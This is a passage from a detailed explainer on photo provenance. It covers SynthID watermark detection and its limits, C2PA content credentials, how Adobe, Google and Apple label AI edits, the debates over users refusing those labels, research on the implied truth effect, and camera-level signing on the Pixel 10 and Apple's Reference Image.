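The first error grows when the decoder misses a mark, and the second when it detects a mark in a clean picture. The condition limits d, the visible difference between the picture and its marked copy, to a small amount ε. During training the engineers also rotate, compress, crop and recolour the marked pictures, so that the decoder learns to find patterns that survive such changes. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any model.

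The decoder produces a score, and Google has to choose the threshold above which it will report a mark. Lowering the threshold reduces missed marks but adds false positives, which are reports of a mark in a picture that has none.

To test a version of SynthID that it offers to partners, Google used 10,000 photographs and 30 common changes, including filters, rotation, compression and overlaid text. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000. It found 99.98 per cent of the marks after changes of random strength and 99.72 per cent after changes of the maximum strength tested. The best competing method found 90.62 per cent in the random-strength test. Google ran the comparison itself, but small choices in the set-up are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

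Even a low rate of false positives matters when a company checks many pictures. Suppose it checks a million photographs, of which 10,000 carry the mark. At the rates above, the detector would correctly report 9,998 of them and wrongly report 990 others. About one report in eleven would be false, and a photographer could be wrongly accused. Google can set a stricter threshold in its products than in this test, but the detector would then miss more marked pictures.

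The system compares a new picture's score with the scores of unmarked and marked sample pictures, and declines to answer if the score could plausibly have come from either group. Suppose Google keeps 9,999 unmarked samples and only 4 score as high as the new picture. The chance that an unmarked picture would score this high is then about (4 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.05 per cent, so the detector can safely report a mark.

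### Why small edits escape the watermark

Google began to watermark Reimagine edits with SynthID in February 2025. According to its announcement, *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025), some edits may be too small for SynthID to label and detect, such as a change to the colour of a small flower in the background.

A simple model shows why, though its numbers are illustrative and SynthID's real decoder is more complicated. A detector divides a photo into 10,000 small patches and measures how well each one matches the hidden pattern. In an unmarked patch the reading is noise, with an average of 0 and a typical spread (standard deviation) of 1, while in a marked patch the average is 0.1. A single patch can't show whether the photo is marked, because the noise is ten times as large as the signal.

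Adding up all the patches changes this. The signal grows in proportion to the number of patches, but the noise only with its square root, because random errors partly cancel. An unmarked photo gives a total near 0, with a spread of 100, while a fully marked photo gives a total near 1,000. A threshold of 309 lets through one unmarked photo in 1,000. If the editor marks only the area that the model generated, the result depends heavily on size:

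| Share of the photo with the mark | Average total | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 500 | 97% |
| 30% | 300 | 46% |
| 10% | 100 | 2% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.14% |

When an edit covers 1 per cent of the photo, the detector finds it at a rate barely above its false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

Checking small areas separately does not solve the problem. If the detector tested 100 squares, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 9.5 per cent of unmarked photos. Raising the threshold to prevent this would make the detector miss small edits again. Gowal and colleagues list detecting partly marked pictures among future work.

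A vendor could mark the whole photograph no matter how small the edit is. The detector would then return the same result for a recoloured flower and an entirely generated street, unless the hidden message distinguished them. Google's caveat suggests that the company did not mark the whole photograph for Reimagine edits, though it did not explain its method.

The bystander in the street photograph might fill only 1 per cent of the frame. A watermark is least reliable for an edit that small, and a signed manifest is most useful.

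Researchers have tried watermarks that cover only part of a picture. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026) found that larger marked areas were easier to read, as expected, but that inpainting elsewhere in the picture destroyed much of the mark, regardless of the distance between the two areas. The tested software, built on the image model Stable Diffusion, compresses and reconstructs the entire picture, which slightly changes pixels the user never selected. A later edit made with such a program can therefore erase the mark that records an earlier one. An editor that restores the original pixels outside the selected area would avoid this.

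### What each record can hold and what it survives

The table assumes that a watermark covers the whole picture.

| | IPTC field | C2PA manifest | SynthID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | One value for the source, beside captions and credits | Edits, programs, times and earlier versions | A short message: 136 bits in the version Google tested, enough for about 17 characters |
| Who can read it | Anyone with software that shows metadata | Anyone with a checker | Only people with access to Google's detection tools |
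| Who can fake it | Anyone | Someone with a trusted key | A skilled attacker |
| Cropping or re-saving | Survives if the program copies the field | Survives if the program supports C2PA; otherwise the hash fails or the record disappears | Usually survives |
| Screenshot | Lost | Lost | Usually survives |

A screenshot is a new picture of the screen, so it inherits the visible pixels and none of the attached information.

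The watermark can hold a reference to the history of an edit, but not the history itself. The vendor keeps a copy of the manifest in a database, and the number hidden in the pixels leads back to it. C2PA calls this a soft binding. A fingerprint, a code computed from the general look of a picture, can serve the same purpose. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that watermarks and manifests are most useful when the watermark leads to the manifest, and less useful when both only mark a picture as AI-made.

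Young and colleagues listed 60 possible outcomes of checking a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together, and judged that 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, either the file has a valid manifest with a matching hash, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. The second case helps with a copy that has lost its metadata but is otherwise unchanged. Compressing or cropping the copy would change its hash, so the recovered manifest would be only a clue.

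### Deliberate removal and forgery

Invisible watermarks survive everyday changes to a picture more easily than deliberate attempts to remove them. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry in a 2024 research competition, which removed such watermarks almost completely with little damage to the pictures. They conclude that it isn't technically possible to comply with laws requiring marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove".

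*MarkNull* (2026) reports an attempt to remove SynthID itself. The researchers made 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3 model, tried several removal methods, and asked Google's Gemini assistant whether the mark was still there. The mark survived one of the simpler methods but not the advanced ones. The sample is small, but the model had generated each picture in full, so the mark could fill the whole image. It would presumably be easier to remove from a lightly marked photograph.

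This does not contradict Google's 99.98 per cent figure, which is for accidental damage. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Independent evidence remains thin. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, calls for common benchmarks and says the real-world resilience of some newer kinds of watermark is not yet fully understood.

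How well a watermark survives also depends on the type of edit. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) compared its method with an earlier one, EditGuard. EditGuard still identified the owner in about 99 per cent of pictures after local edits, but in only 0.08 per cent after an AI model had rewritten the whole picture. The new method identified the owner every time, but detected tampering in only 79 per cent of cases on average. This matters for editors that redraw the full image from a typed request, because one ordinary edit can affect an older watermark in the same way as an attack.

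Someone can also forge an AI watermark on a genuine photo so that people will dismiss it. Young and colleagues rate watermarks alone as weak against forgery and signed records as strong. Google's engineers try to tie each SynthID pattern to the content of its picture, so that an attacker can't simply copy it to another picture. They also suggest checking for a matching fingerprint in a database before trusting a mark that could incriminate someone.

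Signed records also have weaknesses. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) summarises earlier security work in which some attackers replaced a manifest with one containing different claims, and others crafted pictures that matched another picture's soft binding and so were linked to its history.

Giving everyone access to a watermark detector would help viewers most, but it would also let attackers keep changing a file until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues therefore want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a vendor releases a detector publicly. C2PA does not have this problem, because reading a signature does not help anyone forge one.

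### What a valid signature does not prove

A validly signed manifest can still contain false statements. A program can sign the claim that a camera took a picture even if it didn't, as the Nikon case showed, and the check will pass until someone reports the key.

The record may also be incomplete. If the user had added smoke to the street photograph in a program that strips manifests and then cropped the result in Photoshop, the only manifest would accurately describe an opened file and a crop but omit the smoke.

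The signature also does not identify the person who made the edit. The key usually belongs to the vendor or the maker of the device, so manifest 3 shows which company's software removed something, but not who asked for the removal. The signature does not verify the caption either. A camera can sign an unaltered photo of a staged scene, and a user can post a fully signed photo of one city as a photo of another.

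Most photographs have no manifest, so a missing one is not evidence of honesty or fraud. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats the origin of a picture without a manifest as unresolved and considers a conflict between a watermark and a signed history a better reason to investigate.

Even a complete and truthful record can mislead. Young and colleagues describe someone who uses a generative tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photo, then points to the resulting AI record to discredit the whole picture. Suppose the building in the street photograph really was on fire. A person who wanted to deny it could erase a scrap of litter from the pavement and repost the picture, and a simple checker would label it "edited with AI". Showing viewers where the edit was, ideally next to a thumbnail of the earlier version, would show that only the litter had been removed. Version 2.3 of the C2PA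 standard, *Content Credentials* (2026), provides a way to mark edited regions, but this helps viewers only if the editor records the region and the checker displays it.

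## When each vendor applies the record, and whether users can refuse it

A photograph carries a record of an edit only if the editing program writes one, usually when the user saves or exports the file. The vendor decides whether the program always writes the record, asks the user first, or never writes it. Adobe, Google and Apple now write some record automatically or have promised to. Photoshop users have argued about this the longest, because Adobe left much of the decision to them until August 2026.

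### Photoshop before and after August 2026

Photoshop can write an automatic record and an optional one. Adobe says in its FAQ on AI labelling that its apps attach C2PA metadata whenever someone uses a "qualifying" generative tool to create or change a picture, and that users can't disable it. It cites new transparency laws, including those of California and the EU, as the reason. This automatic record covers little beyond the use of AI.

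The optional record is older than the automatic one. Users turn it on in Photoshop's Window menu or in the settings, and it attaches their name and edit history to the file. Adobe presents it as a way for users to get credit for their work. Both records follow the C2PA standard, but Adobe tends to call the optional one "Content Credentials" and the automatic one "C2PA metadata", so someone who has switched Content Credentials off could reasonably expect a file with no record.

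A user of Lightroom, Adobe's other main photo editor, complained that photos edited with the Generative Remove tool still had an AI label on export, although Content Credentials were off. An Adobe forum moderator replied that this was by design, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). Switching off the optional record can make the editing look worse, because the file then shows that a model changed something but not that the rest of the work was an ordinary crop and colour correction.

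For three years, users on Adobe's forums gave conflicting accounts of when Photoshop applied Content Credentials and whether they could refuse them, and most were probably right about their own copy of Photoshop. *Forced Content Credentials on my Art* (September 2023) objected to a notice at export that Photoshop was applying a credential because of generative AI. In February 2025, SK321 made an entirely AI-generated image in Photoshop 26.3 and saw no credential in the export window. Another user replied that SK321 had to enable the feature in preferences first. An older Adobe help page, *Secure your image's attribution and history data with Content Credentials*, describes an export menu that let users attach the record to the file, publish it to Adobe's cloud, or choose "None".

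By spring 2026, whether Photoshop applied the record depended on the tool. In *Photoshop forces AI-generated label even after AI layers are removed or hidden*, ThioJoe (2026) tested version 27.6 and found that Generate Image, which makes a new picture from a prompt, triggered the record but Generative Fill did not. In June, a user of version 27.8 used a generative tool to remove something from a photo and could still decline the credential at export. These tests suggest that Adobe first made the record compulsory for newly generated images and extended it to edits in August. This fits Adobe's *Content Credentials overview* (2026), dated 2 April, in which the company promises automatic credentials only for content generated with Firefly and its programming interfaces.

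*Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports* (ahweber, 2026) doesn't fit this pattern. In June, ahweber complained that every exported file had a record naming Firefly, whether or not AI was used. A volunteer on the forum blamed the Remove tool, which can use Firefly without the user realising. But the same discussion includes the successful refusal in version 27.8, so the Remove tool alone doesn't explain the complaint.

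Software faults added to the confusion. Adobe (2026) acknowledged in its release notes that Photoshop had not applied credentials when people wrote prompts in languages other than English, and that credentials could be missing from non-English editions of versions 27.2 to 27.7. Two users could make the same edit in the same version, and only one of the files might have credentials. CShubert (2026), a community manager at Adobe, listed other faults the company had fixed in the test version that summer. Photoshop had lost credentials when a user undid a step, when the computer went offline during a save, and when a file had a Japanese name.

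Users can't refuse the AI record for a qualifying edit in Photoshop 2027, the current version, which Adobe released in November 2026. According to Adobe's account of the rollout, work finished before the August change has no automatic record, except where an app such as Firefly's website already applied one. A Photoshop file without a record may be older than the rule, come from a faulty copy of Photoshop, or contain no generative edit.

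### The clause against removal

Adobe's ban on removing records is older than Photoshop's compulsory record for edits. In the guidelines for its generative AI features, last updated on 15 May 2026, Adobe (2026) tells users that they "must not remove, alter, or disable any Content Credentials." The clause makes no exception for records that are wrong, and Adobe reserves the right to disable the account of anyone who breaks the guidelines.

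Until August, this clause fit poorly with the software, which in June still let users decline a credential at export. The clause could be read generously as protecting only records that Adobe had already attached, so that declining an optional one didn't count, but the word "disable" makes that reading a little strained. Since August the problem hardly arises, because users have nothing left to decline.

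Users can still delete the record after export. In the forum discussion *Will Content Credentials ever be optional?* (LiquidFractal, 2026), one participant described the AI tag as tamper-proof, and ThioJoe replied that a small utility could delete it from a PNG file by removing one header. The contract is the only barrier, and users who want to deceive have the least reason to respect it.

### Google Photos

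Google added its records one at a time over about a year. In October 2024, Fisher (2024) wrote in *More transparency for AI edits in Google Photos* that pictures edited with Magic Editor, Magic Eraser and Zoom Enhance already had an IPTC field marking the use of generative AI, and that the app would now show this next to the file name and location. Google would also use IPTC fields for Add Me, which blends two photos to put the photographer into a group shot and doesn't use generative AI. In February 2025, Google added SynthID to Reimagine edits, which people could check with the "About this image" feature (Google). It added C2PA records later that year with the Pixel 10 (Google).

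According to a Google help page, if a photo has valid Content Credentials, Google Photos adds to them after every edit, including a crop. If it has none, the app creates a record only when the user saves an AI edit.

Google doesn't explain the difference on that page, but it makes technical sense. A crop breaks the hash in any existing manifest, so the app has to sign the photo again or leave it with a record that fails the check. A photo without a manifest doesn't have this problem, and adding a record to it would reveal little because the app can't verify anything that happened before the crop.

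If the street photograph comes from a phone that doesn't sign its pictures and the user crops it in Google Photos, the file has no Content Credentials. When the user then erases the bystander with Magic Eraser, the app creates a record. If the photo had come from a Pixel 10, which signs at capture, the record would also have included the crop.

When people open the information panel of such a picture, Google Photos shows a summary of the record under the heading "How this was made". An edit with generative AI appears as "Edited with AI tools", and a crop as "Edited with non-AI tools". If another company's program recorded an edit without stating whether it used AI, the label reads "May have been edited by AI tools".

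Google's signing rule applies to edits on mobile devices, and Content Credentials aren't available in the web version of Google Photos. When the phone is offline, the app doesn't always sign or maintain credentials. If an honest user crops a signed photo offline and the app doesn't update the record, the photo might later produce the same error as one that somebody had tampered with.

Google Photos also reads only versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the standard, and its summary doesn't show which part of a picture changed, so a viewer can't tell that an edit affected only a scrap of litter. The app can't read records stored outside the file. Adobe's older help page recommended publishing credentials to its cloud so that they could be recovered if a website stripped them from the picture. If a Photoshop user did this without also attaching the record to the file, Google Photos would show no history for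 the picture.

Google doesn't describe a setting for turning the record off. In a separate post on its cameras, it states the same rule for edits, specifying JPEG files that already have credentials. That post also lists "Useable offline" as a design goal, but Google's help page shows that the Photos app hasn't fully met it.

### Apple

Apple first labeled Clean Up edits in a 2024 test version of iOS 18.1, in which the Photos app showed "Modified with Clean Up" in the information panel of an edited picture. 9to5Mac's *iOS 18.1 labels images edited with Clean Up, here's how to tell* reported that the file's metadata also contained the entry "Apple Photos Clean Up". At that time, only devices running Apple's new test software showed the label. Anyone else needed a computer or special software to find the metadata entry, and some messaging apps removed it.

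This label was easy to miss but more informative than Google's. Clean Up could only remove things, so a viewer who read the label knew that something in the original scene was missing. Google's "Edited with AI tools" could mean that the user had removed a bystander or added a fire.

Apple chose a different method for iOS 27. In June, Apple (2026) announced that photos adjusted with Apple Intelligence would automatically include a hidden SynthID watermark. MacRumors (2026) reported that pictures from the new Image Playground would also carry it. In *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, McCormack, Apple's camera chief, said the watermark would arrive "later this year". iOS 27 and its editing tools came out in September, but neither Apple's announcement nor McCormack tied the watermark to that date, so iPhone edits may not carry it yet.

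It is also unclear who will be able to read Apple's marks. Even Google's own tools for detecting SynthID may not recognise marks from iPhones. The watermark would still be an improvement on the 2024 entry for pictures that people share, because that entry doesn't always survive sharing.

### The street photograph in the three vendors' programs

The table shows what each program adds when the user makes one of the three edits with its generative tools.

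| | Photoshop, since August 2026 | Google Photos on a phone | Apple, iOS 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the bystander | C2PA record | C2PA record | "Modified with Clean Up" label (introduced in 2024); SynthID announced |
| Widen the frame | C2PA record | C2PA record | SynthID announced |
| Add smoke | C2PA record | C2PA record; also SynthID if made with Reimagine | SynthID announced, in Image Playground |
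| On by default? | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Apple's announcement |
| Can the user refuse? | No | Google describes no way to | Apple describes the watermark as automatic |

Photoshop users can avoid the record by erasing the bystander by hand with the Clone Stamp, but they can't refuse it if they use the generative tool. That is fair if people know which tools are generative, but many people don't know this.

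### Which tools leave a label

In September 2025, the Canadian Association for Photographic Art (CAPA) tried to sort this out for its members. CAPA's *AI Tool Guidelines* divide the tools in Photoshop and several other programs into those that trigger a label and those that don't. For Photoshop, the list includes:

| No Content Credentials added | Content Credentials added |
|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, colour and cropping | Generative Fill |
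| Clone Stamp and Spot Healing Brush | Generative Expand |
| Denoise | Generative Upscale |
| Sky Replacement | Replacing a background with a generated one |
| Remove tool with generative AI off | Remove tool on "Auto" or with generative AI on |

The last row shows how easily someone can get a label by accident. The Remove tool does the same job in either mode, but in "Auto" the software chooses the method, and the user may have seen only a speck of dust disappear. CAPA also had trouble with the automatic modes. Its list marks Find Distractions, a command that looks for unwanted objects, as safe when set to "Automatic" but flags it when set to "Auto".

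Conversely, Sky Replacement can change the weather and the apparent time of day, but CAPA lists it as unflagged. CAPA's own rules do require that the photographer took the replacement sky. Some tools in Luminar Neo, a rival photo editor, are also unflagged, and CAPA permits one that adds fog and another that reshapes a person's torso. A photographer could cover a street in fog without a flag, but would get one for removing a wire with a generative tool.

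CAPA made the list before Adobe's August change, and Adobe has since attached records to more tools. CShubert announced in September 2026 that the Photoshop test version now records credentials for Relight, which changes the lighting of a picture, and for Enhance Edge, which cleans up coloured fringes around a cut-out. Both can be used without adding or removing an object. The record is correct because a model generates the new pixels, but few viewers would expect an AI label to mean only that the edge around someone's hair was cleaned up.

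The New York Times responded to this uncertainty in November 2026 by telling its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 28.0.0, which Adobe sells as Photoshop 2027, or anything newer on assignments. Two senior picture editors sent the instruction by email. The photographer Peter Baker posted an anonymised copy, and others replied that they had received similar messages from editors and agencies, according to MacTechNews' *Aufdringliche KI*. The editors warned that the new features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users". They also warned that the features could produce "metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated", as quoted in Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026).

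The Times already forbids photographers to add or remove people and objects, by hand or with AI. Its main worry seems to be that an AI label could give a false impression of a photo edited within its rules. The concern is reasonable, but the Photoshop ban solves only part of the problem. Adobe began adding automatic records in August, when Photoshop 2026 was still current, so a photographer who goes back to that version may still get a label from a generative tool. A list of permitted tools and settings would protect the paper better, though it would be harder to write and need frequent updates.

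### Wrong labels and labels that are too broad

A label can come from material that the user imported. LiquidFractal, an artist who refuses to use Firefly on ethical grounds, complained that Photoshop had labelled a piece of digital art as AI-generated and named Firefly as the source. The artist had placed the work in a ready-made mockup template that used Smart Objects, Photoshop's way of embedding one file inside another. Another forum member asked whether the artist was sure where the embedded files had come from. The label would make sense if the mockup's maker had used Firefly, but the thread doesn't establish whether that happened.

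The C2PA standard can handle this case because it records each imported file as a separate ingredient with its own history. A full record could show that the artist drew the picture and that the template contained a generated image. A short notice naming Firefly attributes the template's history to the artist. *Photoshop crediting the art I make myself to AI* (2025) describes a similar problem. The artist drew every part of the artwork by hand, often over weeks, and had used an AI image only for reference, but feared that the label would damage their income and small business.

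In other cases the label remains after the AI content is gone. ThioJoe copied a project that Photoshop had flagged, deleted every layer, and added a blank white one. Photoshop still reported at export that the file used an AI-generated image. A forum volunteer explained that the system doesn't analyse what is in the file and only records that someone used an AI tool at some point. ahweber compared this to wrongly saying that a box contains a ball after the ball has been removed.

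The label is correct as a history of the file, but most viewers will take it as a description of the picture. Photoshop has reason not to clear the label whenever someone deletes an AI layer, because a user could first copy the generated smoke onto another layer and then export an unlabeled file. But a blank white picture has no generated content left to hide, so Photoshop could at least check whether anything from the deleted layer remains.

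ThioJoe proposed tracking the flag by layer. The September notes on Relight and Enhance Edge describe credentials on the output layer, which is a step in that direction. Layer credentials will help only if the record follows copied pixels and Photoshop accounts for deleted layers at export. The volunteer's explanation, that Photoshop detects AI use because Adobe's servers do all the generative work, is out of date because Photoshop now has a Remove model that runs on the user's computer.

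The most common complaint is that labels are accurate but too broad. *Meta tags images as "Made with AI" if You Use Gen Fill* (SK321, June 2024) reports that Instagram put this label on photos that SK321 had edited with Generative Fill, either to widen them from 2:3 to 4:5 for Instagram or to remove a blemish. Widening a photo from 2:3 to 4:5 at the same height makes it 1.2 times as wide, so the model generates one sixth of the final image. "Made with AI" describes such a photo poorly, because the generated part is all at the sides and the subject is untouched.

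Instagram wrote that label, but based it on metadata from Photoshop. Adobe's current record distinguishes between content that a model generated entirely and content that it modified, which avoids the worst version of the mistake. But it does not distinguish among modifications such as a removed speck, a widened background and a burning building.

### Whether the mark should be optional

Some of Adobe's users reject the automatic record on principle. The 2023 complaint was that Adobe had no right to put its mark on a customer's image. LiquidFractal wanted credentials to be optional, or at least accurate. A forum member disagreed, arguing that "if it was optional, the whole point would be gone". Someone in SK321's discussion saw no ethical reason to remove the metadata unless the aim was to deceive.

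The argument against letting users refuse the record is strong where people want to mislead, because they would switch it off and viewers could learn nothing from its absence. Viewers can learn little from its absence even now, since many other programs write no record and a user can delete Adobe's in seconds. An optional record that is on by default would still have some value, because many people never change a default setting and most have nothing to hide. A compulsory record would also cover people who would switch off an optional one but wouldn't bother to delete it from the file. That gain is real but smaller than the forum argument suggests.

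Because the gain is modest, the harm to honest users matters more. When the record was optional, a user could avoid a false label by choosing "None". Now the program applies the label, the guidelines forbid removing it, and they give LiquidFractal no way to correct a claim about Firefly that may be wrong. A vendor that takes away the choice should offer a way to dispute mistakes.

Adobe should also warn people before they trigger a label. ahweber asked how a user could know which tools would do so, since the export notice didn't name them. Users have asked for a single switch that turns off all generative AI, and that request had 158 votes in June. In August 2026, Digital Camera World was still wishing for one, because users had to change each tool separately. The switch would satisfy most of the photographers who want files without the label, and it wouldn't weaken the record, because files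 edited with generative AI would still be labeled. Adobe could also show a small notice when the Remove tool's "Auto" setting is about to use a generative model, so the photographer could choose the Clone Stamp instead.

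## Signing the original photograph

Labels on edited photos also change how people see unlabeled ones. A viewer who knows that Photoshop and Google Photos mark AI edits may assume that an unmarked street photograph is untouched, even though the software may not have recorded an edit or the user may have deleted the record. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, and Google cites it as a reason for capture signing, in which a camera signs a photograph when it is taken.

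### What warnings do to unmarked items

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested the effect on news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In their first experiment, 5,271 people recruited online judged whether headlines were accurate. Compared with a group that saw no warnings, people who saw warnings on some of the false headlines believed those headlines a little less, but believed the unmarked headlines more. In the second experiment, 1,568 people chose which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. The table shows how many of the false headlines they would consider sharing.

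| What the group saw | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without a label |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings on some false headlines and "true" labels on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

In the second group, a warning cut sharing by 13.7 percentage points, but sharing of false headlines without one rose by 6.4 points. If both effects stayed the same size at any level of coverage, warnings would increase the total sharing of false headlines whenever fewer than about 32 per cent of those headlines carried one. The assumption is rough, since people who rarely see a warning have less reason to read anything into its absence. Still, a labelling scheme that misses most edited pictures could do some harm.

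Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and Britain. People trusted headlines less when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false, but the drop was a third as large as with a "false" label. Both studies used headlines, so the results may not apply to photographs. Google's Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, go further than this evidence allows when they write that users falsely believe unlabelled content is "not AI" if only synthetic content has a label. The 6.4-point gain suggests that some users shift in that direction, but far from all.

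The third group in the headline experiment gives the best support for capture signing. When some true headlines were also labeled, the unlabeled false ones lost their advantage and did slightly worse than in the group without labels. Google's plan follows the same logic and would replace the division between "AI" and "not AI" with one between media that has verifiable proof of how it was made and media that doesn't.

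Dividing photos into signed and unsigned creates a problem for honest people whose cameras don't sign them. Suppose 80 of every 100 photos online are genuine, 20 are fakes, and no fake has a valid signature. If cameras sign 5 per cent of the genuine photos, an unsigned photo still has a 79 per cent chance of being genuine. If they sign 90 per cent, the chance falls to 29 per cent. Viewers would then have good reason to doubt unsigned photos, including real ones from people with older phones.

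### How the Pixel 10 signs every photo

The Pixel 10, which Google released in 2025, was the first Pixel to attach Content Credentials to every photo from its own camera app. The user doesn't have to turn anything on. For each JPEG, the app writes a C2PA manifest that describes how the camera made the picture.

Anyone who stole the signing key could sign any picture with it, so Google puts most of its effort into protecting the key. The phone generates the key inside its Titan M2 security chip, which is designed to resist attempts to extract it. Software can use the chip to sign something but can't read the key.

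The phone must also qualify for a certificate. Its hardware uses Android Key Attestation to give Google's certification authority evidence that the key is in a genuine phone and that the phone started up in a certified version of Android. This evidence also shows how recently the phone received security updates and which app asked for the key. Google can therefore refuse to certify an imitation camera app or a phone whose operating system someone has replaced.

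If one key signed many photos, people could link them to each other. Suppose someone posts the street photograph under their own name and a picture of a protest anonymously. If the same key had signed both, anyone could compare the two certificates and identify the photographer. The Pixel 10 avoids this by using each key and certificate for only one photo. Google also certifies keys without asking for a user account, and it promises not to log IP addresses that could lead back to a user.

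Lynch and Hanna call it "cryptographically impossible" to link two photos in this way. That is true of the keys, but location metadata or a recognisable scratch on the lens could still connect the pictures. Google's promise about IP addresses is weaker protection than the one-use certificate, because outsiders can check that two photos have different keys but can't check Google's logs.

The trusted date that keeps a signature valid after its certificate expires normally comes from a server. To date photos without a signal, the Pixel 10 keeps a clock in a protected part of the phone, separate from the one the user can change. The phone sets this clock from a trusted source while online, and the clock keeps running offline as long as the phone stays switched on.

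C2PA's certification programme gave the Pixel camera app Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating it had then defined. The rating requires hardware-backed evidence that the app and device are genuine. It is a useful sign of careful design, although the programme relies on vendors' own reports.

A remaining weakness is that the camera app signs the photo after the phone has processed it, so the signature depends on all the software that handled the picture before then. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system.

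### How Apple Reference Image works

Apple moved the signature to the start of that process with Reference Image, a feature released in September 2026 for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Explaining the design, Apple (2026) argues that signing at the end lets an attacker insert false pixels between the sensor and the rest of the phone, or take over the operating system and alter the picture before the phone signs it.

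Signing the sensor's output directly creates a different problem, because nobody can view that output as a normal picture. Each point on a typical sensor records only one colour, and software has to work out the other two, a step called demosaicing. Apple therefore divides the work between the phone and its own servers.

1. In the factory, each sensor generates a secret key that never leaves it. Apple certifies the matching public key and records which security chip belongs to the same phone.
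2. The user turns on Reference Image in the settings and selects Reference mode in the camera app. The sensor restarts in a mode that stops its firmware from changing pixels, and it signs the raw data straight after capture.
3. The phone's security chip signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as digital zoom and focal length.
4. The phone adds two time-stamps from Apple's servers, one from before the photo and one from after it.
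5. The phone saves all this as a "digital negative" linked to the ordinary photo.
6. If the user later taps the Reference badge, the phone sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that Apple built to process personal data without seeing it. They check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the security chip came from the same phone.
7. The servers turn the negative into a viewable JPEG with as little processing as possible, and Apple signs the result.

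The two time-stamps replace the phone's own clock. The phone collects the first about every 15 minutes when it has a connection. If it got one at 14:00, took the street photograph at 14:07 and got the second at 14:08, anyone can be sure the photo was taken in those eight minutes. After a day without a signal, the window could be a day long. According to *«Apple Reference Image»* (Rechsteiner, 2026), Apple uses 31 March 2026 as the earliest date if it can't verify the first time-stamp, because the feature didn't exist before then.

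Apple's servers also run a neural network that scores whether the raw data have the physical properties of real data from an iPhone sensor. The score is an estimate, whereas a file either passes or fails the signature check. Apple lets outside experts inspect the server software, according to its paper, quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), but it keeps the workings of the scoring model private.

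The negative can stay on the phone indefinitely before the servers develop it. Afterward, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the user restores it.

### Why the bystander stays visible

When the user erases the bystander with Clean Up, only the ordinary photo changes. Apple makes the reference image from the sensor's signed data, which never pass through an editor, so the bystander still appears in it whether the user edits the photo before or after asking for the reference. If the user extends the frame or adds smoke, the reference shows the original frame and the building without smoke.

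The viewer can switch between the two pictures in Apple's Photos app to see what the edit changed, which a label such as "Edited with AI tools" does not show. The viewer has to find the difference, though, and gets no explanation of how the user made it. A user who removed a bystander to protect that person's privacy needs to avoid sharing the reference.

The Pixel's record describes the edit rather than the original photograph, so someone who wants to know what the camera captured may have only a thumbnail, if the record includes one.

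The podcaster Bart Busschots first assumed that Apple should simply have adopted C2PA. By an October episode, *Apple Reference Image -v- C2PA* (Busschots, 2026), he had concluded that Apple had solved a slightly different problem and that both systems were useful. He has a point, since C2PA keeps a picture's history, Apple's system keeps a trustworthy version of the original, and one photo can have both.

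| | Pixel 10 | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| Which photos | Every JPEG from Google's camera app | Only photos that the user takes in Reference mode |
| What the camera signs | The processed photo | Raw sensor data |
| After an edit | A new manifest describes the edit | The reference image still shows the original scene |
| Source of the date | Protected clock in the phone | Two time-stamps from Apple's servers |
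| Who can check it | Anyone with a C2PA checker | People with a current Apple operating system |

### Default signing and opt-in signing

9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came* reports, based on a test version, that photos taken in the normal camera mode lack the data Apple needs to authenticate them later. An iPhone owner therefore has to anticipate a dispute before taking the photo. A photojournalist can do that, but someone who happens to see a building on fire probably won't stop to change modes. Google's default also covers people who don't plan ahead.

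Apple presumably doesn't expect most people to use the mode. 9to5Mac's *Apple authenticating iPhone photos is just the start* describes it as mainly for journalists and people involved in legal cases. Reference images get only basic processing, so they may look duller than ordinary iPhone photos, but the user keeps the ordinary photo too.

Availability also varies by location. Apple (2026) did not offer the feature in China at launch, citing regulation. In the EU, iPhone 18 Pro owners could not take reference photos at launch, although people there could develop and view them.

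### Which other companies can use it

More than 500 companies have joined C2PA, and a newspaper can check a Pixel photo with any member's checking software. Google also encourages other Android developers to build signing into their apps with the same hardware features. Apple lets other companies' apps display reference images, but only on iPhones, iPads and Macs with version 27 of their operating systems. A picture desk that uses Windows can't check one of these images on its own computers, and neither can most people who might see it online.

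### Privacy and trust in one company

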